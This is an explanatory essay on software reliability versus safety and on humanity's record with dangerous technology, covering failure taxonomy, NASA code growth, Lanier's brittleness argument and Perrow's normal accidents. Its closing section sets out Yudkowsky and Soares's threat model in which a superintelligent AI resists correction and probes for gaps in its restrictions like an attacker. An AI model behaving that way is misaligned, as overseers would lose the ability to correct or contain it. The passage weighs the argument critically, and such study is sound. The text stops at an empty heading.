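# Software reliability, the safety record of powerful technology, and what they imply for advanced AI

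## What reliability and safety mean for software

Software reliability is the probability that a program does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. Lives began to depend on it when engineers let programs control dangerous machines. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, recalls in a column for Communications of the ACM that software seldom controlled such machines directly before about 1980. Today it flies aircraft, sets railway signals and helps to shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency.

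Computers have become vastly more powerful over the decades, but people disagree about whether software has become more dependable at a similar pace. They also disagree about whether humanity's record with dangerous technology gives grounds for confidence or worry. Both disputes bear on advanced AI, because AI systems are software and people are giving them longer tasks and more authority. People can easily talk past one another in these disputes by treating "reliable" and "safe" as synonyms, when the words mean different things.

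### Faults, failures and specifications

A *fault* is a defect in a system's design or code. A *failure* occurs when the system does not do what it is supposed to do. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how a fault leads to a failure. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or condition triggers it. The fault then produces an *error*, which the paper defines as a wrong internal state, such as a wrong number in memory. Many errors have no further effect, for instance because the program never uses the number. If an error affects what the system delivers to its users, the system has failed.

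Usage varies a little. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international standard that starts with the error, which may be a human mistake, and defines the fault as the way that error appears in the software. Under either usage, a program with thousands of faults may hardly ever fail, even though a single fault can be enough to make a program fail every day.

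We judge whether a system has failed against its *specification*, the statement of what it should do. Leveson applies this standard strictly in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), where a component that satisfies its requirements has not failed, even if the requirements were bad. Avižienis and colleagues also count as failures cases where the specification did not adequately describe the system's purpose. Failures are easier to count under the strict definition, though the broader one is probably closer to what a passenger means by the word.

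### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Reliability always refers to stated conditions. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would say the brakes failed, since they did all that their design allowed. *Safety* is a different property, which she defines as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

Her best-known example of the gap is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander's legs gave off a brief false signal as they unfolded, as engineers knew they would. The onboard program treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines, and the craft fell the last 40 metres or so. According to Leveson, the legs and the program both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

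The lander sent no data during its descent, so JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000) gives the early shutdown only as the probable cause, though the review board had little doubt about it. The software also arguably did not meet its requirements. According to an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, it was required to ignore such false signals, but the requirement did not specifically describe them, and the programmers did not properly allow for them. Whether one blames the code or the specification, making each part more reliable would not have saved the mission.

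A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe. A chemical plant may make its product for years without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

A system can also be unreliable but safe. If a railway signal wrongly turns red several times a week, the trains stop and nobody gets hurt. Engineers call such a design fail-safe. They fear the "wrong-side failure", which Network Rail, the owner of Britain's railway infrastructure, defines as one where equipment does not fail safe. The UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Summary of learning* (2023) describes several. At Clapham Junction in 1988, a loose wire left a signal showing "proceed" when it should have shown danger, and 35 people died in the collision that followed.

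Software can also fail in an unsafe way. In October 2017, a signalling computer on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales restarted automatically and did not reload the temporary speed restrictions. The system kept running, and four trains ran on the line without them. One approached a level crossing far above the temporary limit, which was set to give people on the crossing enough warning.

Safety and reliability sometimes conflict. A machine that switches to a safe state at every sign of trouble will finish fewer of its jobs. Leveson observes that the most effective protections against accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb also make it less likely to detonate when intended.

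A program's safety also depends on where it is used, so no one can judge it from the program alone. In Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares this to firing a gun in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is much more dangerous in the mall. Her software example is a navigation program that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

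*Security* concerns deliberate attack. In Khlaaf's distinction, safety protects the world from the system, while security protects the system from hostile people and conditions around it. A fault that an attacker can exploit is a *vulnerability*. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, thinks separating safety from security does more harm than good, because an operator may launch a missile by mistake or because an intruder tricked him, and the same design measures could prevent both. The distinction still matters for measuring reliability, because attackers search for faults that ordinary users would find only by chance. A fault that almost never appears in normal use may still be the one an attacker exploits.

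Khlaaf also criticizes some AI researchers for treating a system as safe once it does what people intend. In safety engineering, such a system has only met a requirement, and engineers still have to ask what harm the intended behavior could cause.

### Why software fails differently from hardware

Metal fatigues, contacts corrode and bearings wear, but engineers can measure how long such parts last on average and replace them in time. Code does not wear out, so a program that has run for ten years is the same as it was on the first day. If it fails, the cause is a fault that someone introduced or failed to remove. Removing that fault requires a change to the design, because there is no worn part to replace.

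It also follows that every copy has the same fault. A worn bearing is one machine's problem, but a faulty line of code sits in every machine that runs that version, and a spare computer with the same program and the same input will go wrong at the same moment as the main one. (The advantage is that one good repair, once distributed, fixes them all.)

Probability applies to software failures, as Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. A program that failed on a certain input will fail on it again whenever the circumstances recur exactly, until someone removes the fault. But nobody knows when that input will next occur in use, and this uncertainty is enough to make failure times as unpredictable as those of hardware.

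The deepest difference between software and traditional engineering is in how their systems respond to small changes. David Parnas, a computer scientist, described this in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), after resigning from a panel advising on computing for the US Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. He wrote that traditional engineering deals largely with continuous systems, in which a small change in input always produces a correspondingly small change in output. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and holds twelve, an engineer can be confident that it will hold eleven. Engineers can't make this inference about software. For example, a signed 16-bit counter can hold values up to 32,767. On many machines, adding one to that value changes it to −32,768, and tests at 30,000 and 32,000 would not have revealed this.

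The alternative is to test every case. Engineers did that with early digital devices, which had few states, but programs have far too many. Leveson, in her column for Communications of the ACM, cites an estimate of 10<sup>40</sup> possible states for TCAS, a system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. Checking them all at a billion states per second would take about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> years. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but Parnas notes that they consist largely of small circuits repeated many times, so engineers can test each kind exhaustively. Software rarely has such repetition. Parnas thought that dividing it into small, well-organised modules helps, but that the interactions between modules are still more than a human mind can follow. He did not expect better technology to remove this difference between software and hardware.

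### Failure rates, nines and defect density

Engineers can state reliability as a *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per hour, mile, flight or demand. They choose the unit to suit the system's job. In Littlewood's examples, aircraft flight control must meet a target of one failure in a billion flight hours. The computerised protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has to act only when something goes wrong, had a target of one failure per thousand demands.

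A failure rate alone does not measure how severe each failure is, and it holds only for one pattern of use. Littlewood says that when people speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and the same operating system can be far more dependable at one site than at another.

*Nines* are shorthand for percentages close to 100. Three nines means 99.9%, and five nines means 99.999%. For the share of time a service is up, three nines allow nearly nine hours of downtime a year and five nines a little over five minutes. Littlewood mentions a US air traffic control system allowed 3 seconds a year, or seven nines. The figure doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. Five minutes a year could be one outage during an emergency or 300 outages of a second each. A system may also be counted as up when its output is wrong, as the Cambrian signalling system's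 was.

*Defect density* is the number of known faults per thousand lines of code. Developers can measure it before anyone uses the product, which is much of its appeal. But the count depends on how thoroughly they searched, and it treats all faults alike, even though some appear far more often than others. Edward Adams published data on this in 1984 for large IBM systems, which Littlewood reproduces. Adams sorted the faults in nine products by how long each would take, on average, to appear. About a third were in the rarest class, where each fault would appear once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Around one in a hundred or fewer were in the most frequent class, where each would appear about every 19 months.

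Based on the table's figures for the first product, the rarest class (the faults that least often cause failures) holds 34% of the faults but causes under 1% of the failures, while the most active class holds 0.7% of the faults and causes more than 40% of the failures. Removing every fault in the rarest class would cut the defect density by a third, but users would see almost no reduction in failures.

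A falling fault density doesn't necessarily mean fewer faults, because programs grow. Leveson put the software in a 2019 car at over 100 million lines. At an illustrative rate of one fault per thousand lines, that software would have over 100,000 faults.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose that a process has 100 steps, that every one of them must go right, and that each is 99% reliable. The chance that the whole process succeeds is

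0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. The odds of success are already no better than even at 69 steps. To succeed 99% of the time overall, the process needs a per-step reliability *p* such that *p*<sup>100</sup> = 0.99. That gives

*p* = 0.99<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.9999,

or one failure in about 10,000 steps instead of one in 100. In general, a process that becomes ten times as long needs roughly a tenth of the failures per step just to stay as dependable as it was.

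The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that nothing repairs a failed one. Leveson lists similar conditions for combining the reliabilities of parts, including that each part behaves the same alone as in the whole and that there are no feedback loops, and argues that complex modern systems violate them. Some violations make success more likely than calculated. If a check catches and repairs nine failed steps out of ten, each step becomes 99.9% reliable in effect, and the process succeeds about 90% of the time. If failures cluster in the same few runs, more of the other runs finish without one. But parts that each work perfectly can still do damage in combination, and multiplying their reliabilities will not reveal this risk.

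### What "keeping pace" could mean

The claim that reliability has, or has not, kept pace with power can refer to at least three measures: failures per hour of use, the total number of failures, or the expected harm as systems gain scale and authority. These can move in opposite directions.

Suppose people use a system for a million hours a year, and it fails once per thousand hours. Some years later, its makers have cut the failure rate to once per ten thousand hours, and people use it for 100 million hours a year. Each user sees a tenfold improvement in reliability, but total failures have risen from 1,000 to 10,000 a year. If the system has also moved from suggesting decisions to carrying them out, and the average failure does five times the damage, yearly harm has risen fiftyfold. If its makers had instead added safeguards that cut the average damage to a twentieth of its original level,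 yearly harm would have halved despite the extra failures.

Expected harm is a better measure than the failure rate per hour for a society deciding how much to entrust to a technology, though the hourly rate is the natural measure for someone deciding whether to board an aircraft. Expected harm has to include the harm that systems do while working exactly as specified. It is also the hardest measure to estimate, because one large enough disaster can outweigh all the small failures on record.

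Some people reading the record argue that software reliability improves far more slowly than computing power, so the gap between what computers can do and what people can trust them to do keeps widening. Others argue that humanity has handled its dangerous technologies badly, which is a bad sign for a more powerful one. A third group disagrees with both and argues that engineers make dangerous technology safe over time by building it, watching it fail and correcting what went wrong.

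## The view that software reliability falls behind computing power

The view that software reliability lags behind computing power goes back to the 1960s. In October 1968, more than fifty experts from eleven countries attended a conference on "software engineering" in Garmisch, Germany, sponsored by the NATO Science Committee. Naur and Randell (1969) edited the proceedings, *Software Engineering*. *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (Dvorak, 2009) quotes a position paper that described "a widening gap between ambitions and achievements in software engineering". Its author was alarmed that failures in large programs seemed unavoidable at a time when a malfunction could already cost lives. Another participant, J. W. Graham, quoted in a book published by Manning, compared his colleagues' method to building a whole aeroplane, pushing it off a cliff and starting again after it crashed.

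People came to call this situation the "software crisis". The historian Haigh (2010) argues in *Dijkstra's Crisis* that the phrase caught on mainly through a lecture four years after the conference, and that the conference drew a narrower group than its reputation suggests. By his count, 28 of the 53 full participants had contributed to Algol, a programming language, or to closely related work. No manager responsible for corporate programs such as payroll attended. Much of the testimony therefore came from people who wrote compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) and other systems software, and it may not have applied to business software.

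### Why bigger machines made programming harder

The lecturer was Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist accepting the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Early machines were slow and had little memory, so programmers used much of their ingenuity to make programs fit. Dijkstra (1972) recalled in *The Humble Programmer* that people often expected more powerful machines to end programming problems. Machines then became over a thousand times more powerful, and the problems got worse.

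Dijkstra's main explanation was that society's ambitions had grown in proportion to the machines. Tasks that no programmer would have dreamed of attempting became feasible, and programmers were then expected to do them. On this account, programmers can get better every year and still fall behind if the tasks grow faster than their skill. Dijkstra didn't expect better tools to solve the problem, because programmers who had them would move on to tasks that were still too hard. He gave a smaller part of the blame to new hardware features such as interrupts, which are signals that reach the processor at unpredictable moments and make errors hard to reproduce.

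He nevertheless thought it a real possibility that, well before 1980, programmers would be able to build the kind of systems that were then straining their abilities with a few percent of the labour they then required, and with almost no bugs. They would have to write only programs that a human mind can follow, and develop each program alongside a proof that it was correct. Testing would not be enough, because although it can reveal bugs, it can never show that a program has none.

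Programmers did not reach that goal by 1980. Almost four decades after the lecture, Dvorak estimated that a good team with a very good process still leaves about one defect per thousand lines of code after all testing. Brian Randell, who had co-edited the Garmisch proceedings, wrote in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* that packaged software, an industry that did not exist in 1968, had been very successful. But he found that some large, custom-built systems still suffered from much the same problems as before. One likely reason is that the maker of a package can spread the cost of finding and repairing faults over many customers, while a custom system has only one.

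### Brooks on essential and accidental complexity

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* that no single invention would solve the difficulties of writing software. He divided these difficulties into two kinds. *Essential* complexity comes from the problem itself. For example, a payroll program has to handle every tax rule and exception in the law, whatever language it is written in. *Accidental* complexity comes from the tools used to build the software, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer. Dvorak adopts the distinction but prefers the word "incidental", because engineers make design choices deliberately.

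Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would, within a decade, bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity. The reasoning is simple arithmetic. If accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of all the effort, then removing every one of them speeds up the work by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*).

If *a* is one half, the work goes twice as fast. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least 0.9. Brooks thought accidental difficulty was unlikely to still be nine-tenths of the work, because high-level programming languages and other advances had already removed much of it. He thought most of the effort now went into deciding exactly what a program should do and getting its design right.

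He also doubted that anyone would find a theory to simplify the essential part. Physicists study very complex objects too, but they trust that unifying principles exist. Software engineers can't expect the same, because much of the complexity they face is arbitrary and comes from rules and interfaces that different people designed at different times.

Brooks's arithmetic is about effort and applies only loosely to reliability. Adams's IBM data showed that a small fraction of faults can cause a large share of failures, so a technique that eliminated those faults could make a program far more reliable without saving much work. The argument also allows smaller gains to compound. Four techniques that each doubled productivity would together multiply it by sixteen, and Brooks expected steady progress of this sort. The limit also does not apply to a tool that takes over the essential work, as some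 people hope AI coding systems will.

### Lanier on brittle software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, argued against technologists who expected computers to become superintelligent and overwhelm humanity, perhaps around 2020, because hardware was improving exponentially. He accepted that computer speed for a given cost was doubling about every year and a half, but said that software was not keeping up, which he called the "Great Shame of computer science".

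His central term was *brittleness*. "Software breaks before it bends," he wrote, meaning that a small mismatch tends to stop a program altogether instead of making it slightly worse. Because the pieces have to fit together exactly, replacing an old one is risky and expensive, so old code stays in place and programmers have to write newer code to fit it. This is known as *lock-in*. As a system grows, its maintainers spend more and more of their time on subtle incompatibilities between parts written for different purposes.

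Lanier also argued that faster machines do not make software faster. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new one was far more capable in every respect, but it had to run overnight to index its files. There was more to index, and many algorithms take more than twice as long when the data doubles. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Programmers, under pressure to release new versions quickly, had little time to make things easier for those who came after them.

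He concluded that it is "essentially impossible" to get computers to do complex tasks in a way that is reliable but modifiable, without crashes or security breaches, and that people could only approximate this at great expense. If the next half century of software resembled the last, computers would not become the superintelligent engineers that his colleagues expected, and humanity would live on "a planet of helpdesks". He thought the software faults that drive people crazy were also humanity's best protection, because they would make it expensive to build horrific biological weapons.

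### The replies of Kurzweil and Raymond

In *One Half of an Argument*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), one of Lanier's main targets, denied that complex software has to be brittle. He pointed to the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care, and said he knew of no plane crash caused by automated landing software. These are good counterexamples to the claim that reliable complex software is impossible, but they are weaker against Lanier's full claim, which was about software that people can also modify and afford.

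Kurzweil also thought Lanier was romanticising old computers. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. By 2001, $50 bought a more accurate one with 100,000. Programs still felt slow because users kept demanding more of them, an explanation close to Dijkstra's for the software crisis.

He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. His numbers help Lanier more than he seems to have noticed. At those rates, a decade makes programmers about three times as productive and makes processors about a thousand times better value. Kurzweil showed that software was not standing still, but he conceded that it was improving much more slowly than hardware. (Neither figure measures reliability.)

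Kurzweil's most important reply was that programmers did not have to write out intelligent behaviour rule by rule. They could use self-organising methods such as neural networks, which adjust themselves to data. He said these methods could become more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic.

Lanier repeated his argument in a 2006 essay for the online journal Cato Unbound, and Eric Raymond, an advocate of open-source software, answered it there in *Reply to Lanier*. Raymond thought Lanier had mistaken the faults of Microsoft Windows for faults of software in general. He used Linux, an open-source operating system, and said he had far less trouble than his neighbours who used Windows. He considered robust software a difficult but solvable engineering problem. His evidence is one user's experience, without failure rates, but it suggests that some of the trouble Lanier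 described was avoidable.

Raymond also disputed lock-in, arguing that a company that has captured its whole market can grow only by raising prices, and that its customers eventually find it cheaper to leave. His example was TCP/IP, the open rules that computers use to communicate over the internet, which had displaced the networking systems of individual companies. But the argument depends on an owner raising prices. Nobody charges for TCP/IP, so users face no price increases that would push them to abandon it, even if its design has become outdated.

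### Two claims in Lanier's argument

Lanier argues that brittleness would limit what software can do and that software would remain unreliable. Either claim could be true without the other.

AI progress has counted against the first. *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) severely criticises current software, but it describes AI systems that write code, find many security vulnerabilities and are advancing rapidly at mathematical proof. Lanier had said there was no evidence that humans could write the software for machines that design their own successors. Developers avoided much of this difficulty by training neural networks, as Kurzweil had suggested, though mostly without the detailed brain models he expected them to copy. They did this using the same kind of old, brittle operating systems that Lanier complained about. Lanier's half century runs until 2050, so his prediction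 could still prove correct, but his main reason for it is now much weaker.

The second claim is still disputed. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that we still lack adequate techniques for engineering complex systems and are therefore not ready for human-level AI.

Lanier expected bad software to keep dangerous technologies expensive. That protection fails if software can become very capable while remaining unreliable, because such software can do dangerous things and also fail unpredictably.

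### The growth of code in spacecraft and aircraft

Dijkstra's account implies that programs should grow as machines allow, and NASA has measured this. Its chief engineer's office commissioned the Dvorak study in 2007 because of problems that engineers had traced to flight software, the programs that run on board a spacecraft. The study's line counts, which leave out comments, include these:

| Year | Mission | Lines of code |
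|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Apollo (crewed) | 8,500 |
| 1969 | Mariner 6 | 30 |
| 1975 | Viking | 5,000 |
| 1980 | Space Shuttle (crewed) | 470,000 |
| 1989 | Galileo | 8,000 |
| 1997 | Mars Pathfinder | 175,000 |
| 2005 | Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter | 545,000 |

The overall trend is roughly a tenfold increase every ten years, and the trend in aircraft is similar. Software provided 8% of the functions available to the pilot of an F-4 fighter in 1960 and 80% in the F-22 in 2000. Over the same period, the code grew from about 1,000 lines to 1.7 million (2.5 million elsewhere in the study). The aerospace research group AVSI, on a page about *exponential system complexity*, reports that aircraft code has doubled about every four years for at least five decades.

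Dvorak calculates that at one remaining defect per thousand lines, a spacecraft with a million lines of code would carry 1,000 defects. If each step up in severity is ten times rarer, about 900 of them are harmless, 90 are of medium severity and 9 could end the mission. An exceptionally good process might reduce the total to 100, but if code grows tenfold in a decade, the total would return to 1,000 within ten years.

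These figures are less alarming than they appear. Lines of code are a poor measure of complexity, and engineers count them in different ways. ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication, gives the size of Apollo's software as 36,000 words of assembly language, which is very different from the number in the table. Three of the NASA centres in the study showed no growth trend. Goddard, one of the three, probably showed none because many of its science missions were similar, which fits Dijkstra's view that ambition drives the growth.

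The study did not show that flight software was failing more often. NASA's centres did not collect software measurements consistently, so nobody could tell from the data which kinds of flight software had the most defects. Dvorak also notes that engineers now build systems a thousand times larger than those of 1968, and that much of what seemed complex then is now routine.

### The argument in 2026

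Peter Sewell and Jean Pichon-Pharabod, computer scientists at Cambridge and Aarhus, blame the way people build software. For 75 years, they write, engineers have described in ordinary prose what a system should do, run the program on some chosen inputs, and fixed whatever went wrong.

Prose is easy to read but usually ambiguous, and nobody can automatically test a program against it. One example is GCC, a widely used compiler for the programming language C. C programs often use *pointers*, values that give the location of something in memory. One stage of GCC distinguishes pointers by where they came from, while a later stage treats them as plain numbers. These two treatments are incompatible, and the conflict lasted because nobody had defined precisely what a pointer was. Such mismatches are now hard or even infeasible to repair.

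Their case against relying on tests starts by counting inputs. A megabyte is about eight million bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so a program that reads a megabyte has

2<sup>8,000,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>2,400,000</sup>

possible inputs. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod use the lower round figure of 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>, and compare it with the 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Even an input of ten bytes has about 10<sup>24</sup> possible values, which would take 38 million years to try at a billion per second.

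The number of untested inputs does not by itself show how unreliable a program is. Untested inputs are a risk because of the discontinuity that Parnas described, but most users send a program only a tiny, fairly predictable fraction of its possible inputs, and tests can cover much of that fraction. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod accept that testing makes software work well enough in common cases to sell. But testing fails against attackers, who look for inputs that nobody tried.

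They add that the industry is stuck with designs from the 1960s and 1970s, when computing resources were scarce and malicious attacks almost unknown. Much systems software is still written in C and C++, which make it easy for a program to read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Safer languages and hardware exist, but far too much old code is in use to replace it all. Engineers now have to use protections from that period to contain AI systems trained to find vulnerabilities.

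The companies that could make software more reliable have little reason to do so. A vendor gains by selling a new product early, which is easiest with the tools and skills its engineers already have. Most of the risk falls on its customers and on society. Customers can rarely buy a less risky version, and when they can, many won't pay for it.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod give no failure rates over time, and they are asking for hundreds of millions of dollars for research in their own field, which combines testing with precise specifications and proof. But their diagnosis bears on a question Lanier left open, whether software is unwieldy by nature or because of human error. They think much of the trouble comes from methods and incentives that people could change, so they are closer to Raymond than to Lanier on whether robust software is possible.

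## The view that humanity's record with dangerous technology is poor

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod complain that software makers gain by hurrying while other people carry most of the risk. Critics have said the same about reactors, chemical plants and asbestos mills. People who think humanity has handled dangerous technology badly rely on different arguments. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however hard people try to prevent them. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that some engineering problems combine so many difficulties that people should expect to fail at the first attempt. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001, with a second volume in 2013) collects cases in which people were warned of a danger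 and did too little for years or decades. If Perrow is right, better management will not be enough, whereas the Agency's cases suggest that people needed to act sooner.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow developed *normal accident theory* from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that nothing people design, build or run is perfect. Designers know this, so they add alarms, spare parts and other safeguards. But occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. Perrow calls the result a *system accident*. It is "normal" in that it follows from the nature of the system, even if it is very rare.

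Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that are hard to foresee or understand. An assembly line has little of it, because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can unexpectedly disrupt the earlier one. Designers can't study every combination of failures, because a system with a thousand parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these could never interact, but the designers have to know which ones could.

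The other property is *tight coupling*, where one event leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When it breaks, everyone can see what is happening, though they can't stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought this made contradictory demands on the people who run it. Operators on the spot need freedom to use their own judgement, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small failures, but fast processes need central control. He saw no clear way to resolve this short of massive redesign, and thought society should redesign, scale back or abandon the systems that could do the most damage.

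### Three Mile Island, step by step

The reactor had two separate water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat away from the core, and the secondary circuit used that heat to make steam to drive a turbine. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's book retells his account of what went wrong.

On 28 March 1979, two pumps in the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked through a seal and caused a false control signal. The turbine shut down, and the secondary circuit stopped removing heat from the reactor. Emergency pumps started as they should have, but the valves in their lines were closed. Maintenance workers had closed them two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. Nobody discovered the closed valves for eight minutes.

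The reactor shut itself down by inserting its control rods, which stopped the chain reaction. But the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat for days, and nothing was carrying this heat away. As pressure in the primary circuit rose, a relief valve opened to let some coolant out. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. All of this happened within thirteen seconds. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

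Coolant escaped through the relief valve for 140 minutes, until about a third of it was gone. As the pressure fell, steam formed in the core, and steam removes heat much less well than water. High-pressure pumps began to inject cold water, but the operators cut back the injection just when the core needed more water. Many people later blamed them for this. Their instruments indicated that the pressurizer, a tank that needs a cushion of steam to absorb shocks, was filling with water, and standard procedure was to prevent that.

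According to Perrow, the whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong. Over half of it did melt. The hot metal casing of the fuel rods had reacted with water to produce hydrogen, which exploded in the containment building about ten hours after the accident began. The explosion raised the pressure to half of what the building was designed to withstand. Perrow regarded this as a narrow escape from catastrophe, but a defender of the plant could say that the last barrier held with a good margin.

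### Why added safety devices can make matters worse

Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Perrow argued that extra warnings and safeguards add complexity and may therefore create new kinds of accident.

Engineers usually justify a backup by multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If a pump and its spare each fail independently on 1 in 100 demands, both will fail on 1 in 10,000. If a shared cause, such as a maintenance crew having closed both valves, also disables both pumps on 1 in 1,000 demands, the pair will fail on about 11 in 10,000. A third pump would hardly help if the same crew maintained it.

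Two pumps are still much better than one. But every added device needs its own connections, indicators and maintenance, and each adds less benefit than the last, so at some point the new ways to fail may outweigh the benefit. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work Perrow cites, has argued that redundancy can do more harm than good. This can't be true of every safeguard, since the containment building at Three Mile Island did more good than harm.

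### How much normal accident theory explains

Perrow himself applied the theory narrowly. *Accidents, Normal* lists four famous disasters that happened after his book appeared: the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal chemical plant, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil tanker. He thought none was truly a system accident, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. He thought most accidents start with a preventable failure of a single component, and that they keep happening because managers press for production, investigators blame the operators and the public bears much of the loss. This is a serious criticism of how people run dangerous systems, but it does not imply that accidents are inevitable.

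Even Three Mile Island fits the theory less well than it seems to. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the injection of water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered little damage. If the operators at Three Mile Island had known about the incident, they would probably have recognised their own situation much sooner.

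Another weakness is that the theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. An accident that happens once in thirty years and one that happens once in thirty thousand are equally "normal", so a long period without accidents can't refute the theory. Perrow accepted that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had since become simpler or looser. He called commercial flying about as safe as anything risky can be. He also found it reassuring that scattered computer failures at the start of 2000 did not trigger one another, which suggested that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

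Some evidence supports Perrow's theory. Sagan tested it and a rival theory, which stresses training and learning from experience, on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system. He found the rival inadequate. Wolf and Berniker's study of the petroleum industry also supported Perrow. The theory is probably most useful for comparing designs. If two plants do the same job, the simpler and slower one should have fewer accidents of this kind.

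### Yudkowsky and Soares on "cursed" engineering problems

Perrow wrote mostly about systems that people operate for decades, while Yudkowsky and Soares are more concerned with the first attempt. In their tenth chapter, they examine what has made some engineering problems so hard, call these difficulties "curses", and apply them to *superintelligence*, by which they mean AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. The book's online resources for the chapter, *A Cursed Problem*, define the challenge as getting useful work from such a system reliably and without causing a catastrophe.

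Space probes are hard because engineers can only approximate conditions at the destination, and nobody can go out and repair a probe after launch. Adler, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

With nuclear reactors, Yudkowsky and Soares stress how fast the process runs, how it feeds on itself and how narrow the margin for error is. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. Let *k* be the ratio of one generation to the one before, so that at *k* = 1 the power is steady. Suppose that *k* is 1.001 and a generation lasts a thousandth of a second. If every neutron appeared at once, power would grow each second by a factor of

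1.001<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 2.7,

or about 22,000 in ten seconds. Fortunately, about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear late, some of them by a minute or more, and with these the same 2.7-fold growth takes roughly a minute. But if *k* rises above about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without waiting for the late neutrons, and no operator can respond in time.

The Chernobyl reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, went past this point in April 1986. Its operators were running a safety test to see whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until emergency generators took over. They had let the reactor's power fall too low and withdrawn most of the control rods to raise it again. In this design, boiling in the core could speed up the reaction instead of slowing it down. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to enter, but their graphite tips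 at first strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core. Power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

Computer security adds an intelligent opponent, who looks for the rare cases that a safeguard does not cover.

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligent AI would have all of these difficulties at once. Like a probe, it would be out of reach once it could resist correction. Like a reactor, it would run far faster than its operators and might amplify itself, in this case by improving its own design. If its goals conflicted with its developers' restrictions, it would search for gaps in them, as an attacker does. In a passage Adler quotes, they call the central difficulty "the gap between before and after". Engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work on AI that could.

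Adler adds that nuclear scientists know exactly which multiplication rate makes a reaction run away, while nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI. People who lose a spacecraft can also pay for another.

The historical cases support the claim that such problems are very hard, but they don't show that people always fail at them. In 2012, NASA lowered the Curiosity rover to the surface of Mars on cables from a hovering rocket stage. Its engineers could not test the whole manoeuvre on Earth, but it worked the first time. We can't estimate how often projects with the same difficulties succeed from a list of failures.

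History also can't establish the argument's premises about AI, such as that its goals would conflict with ours or that developers would get only one attempt. One reply to the one-attempt premise is that developers could detect a failure early and switch the system off before it escaped. Adler answers that the detection scheme would then have to work the first time, though he says he is a little torn about this. A scheme that only has to catch failures might be easier to get right than one that has to control the system perfectly.

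### Late lessons from early warnings

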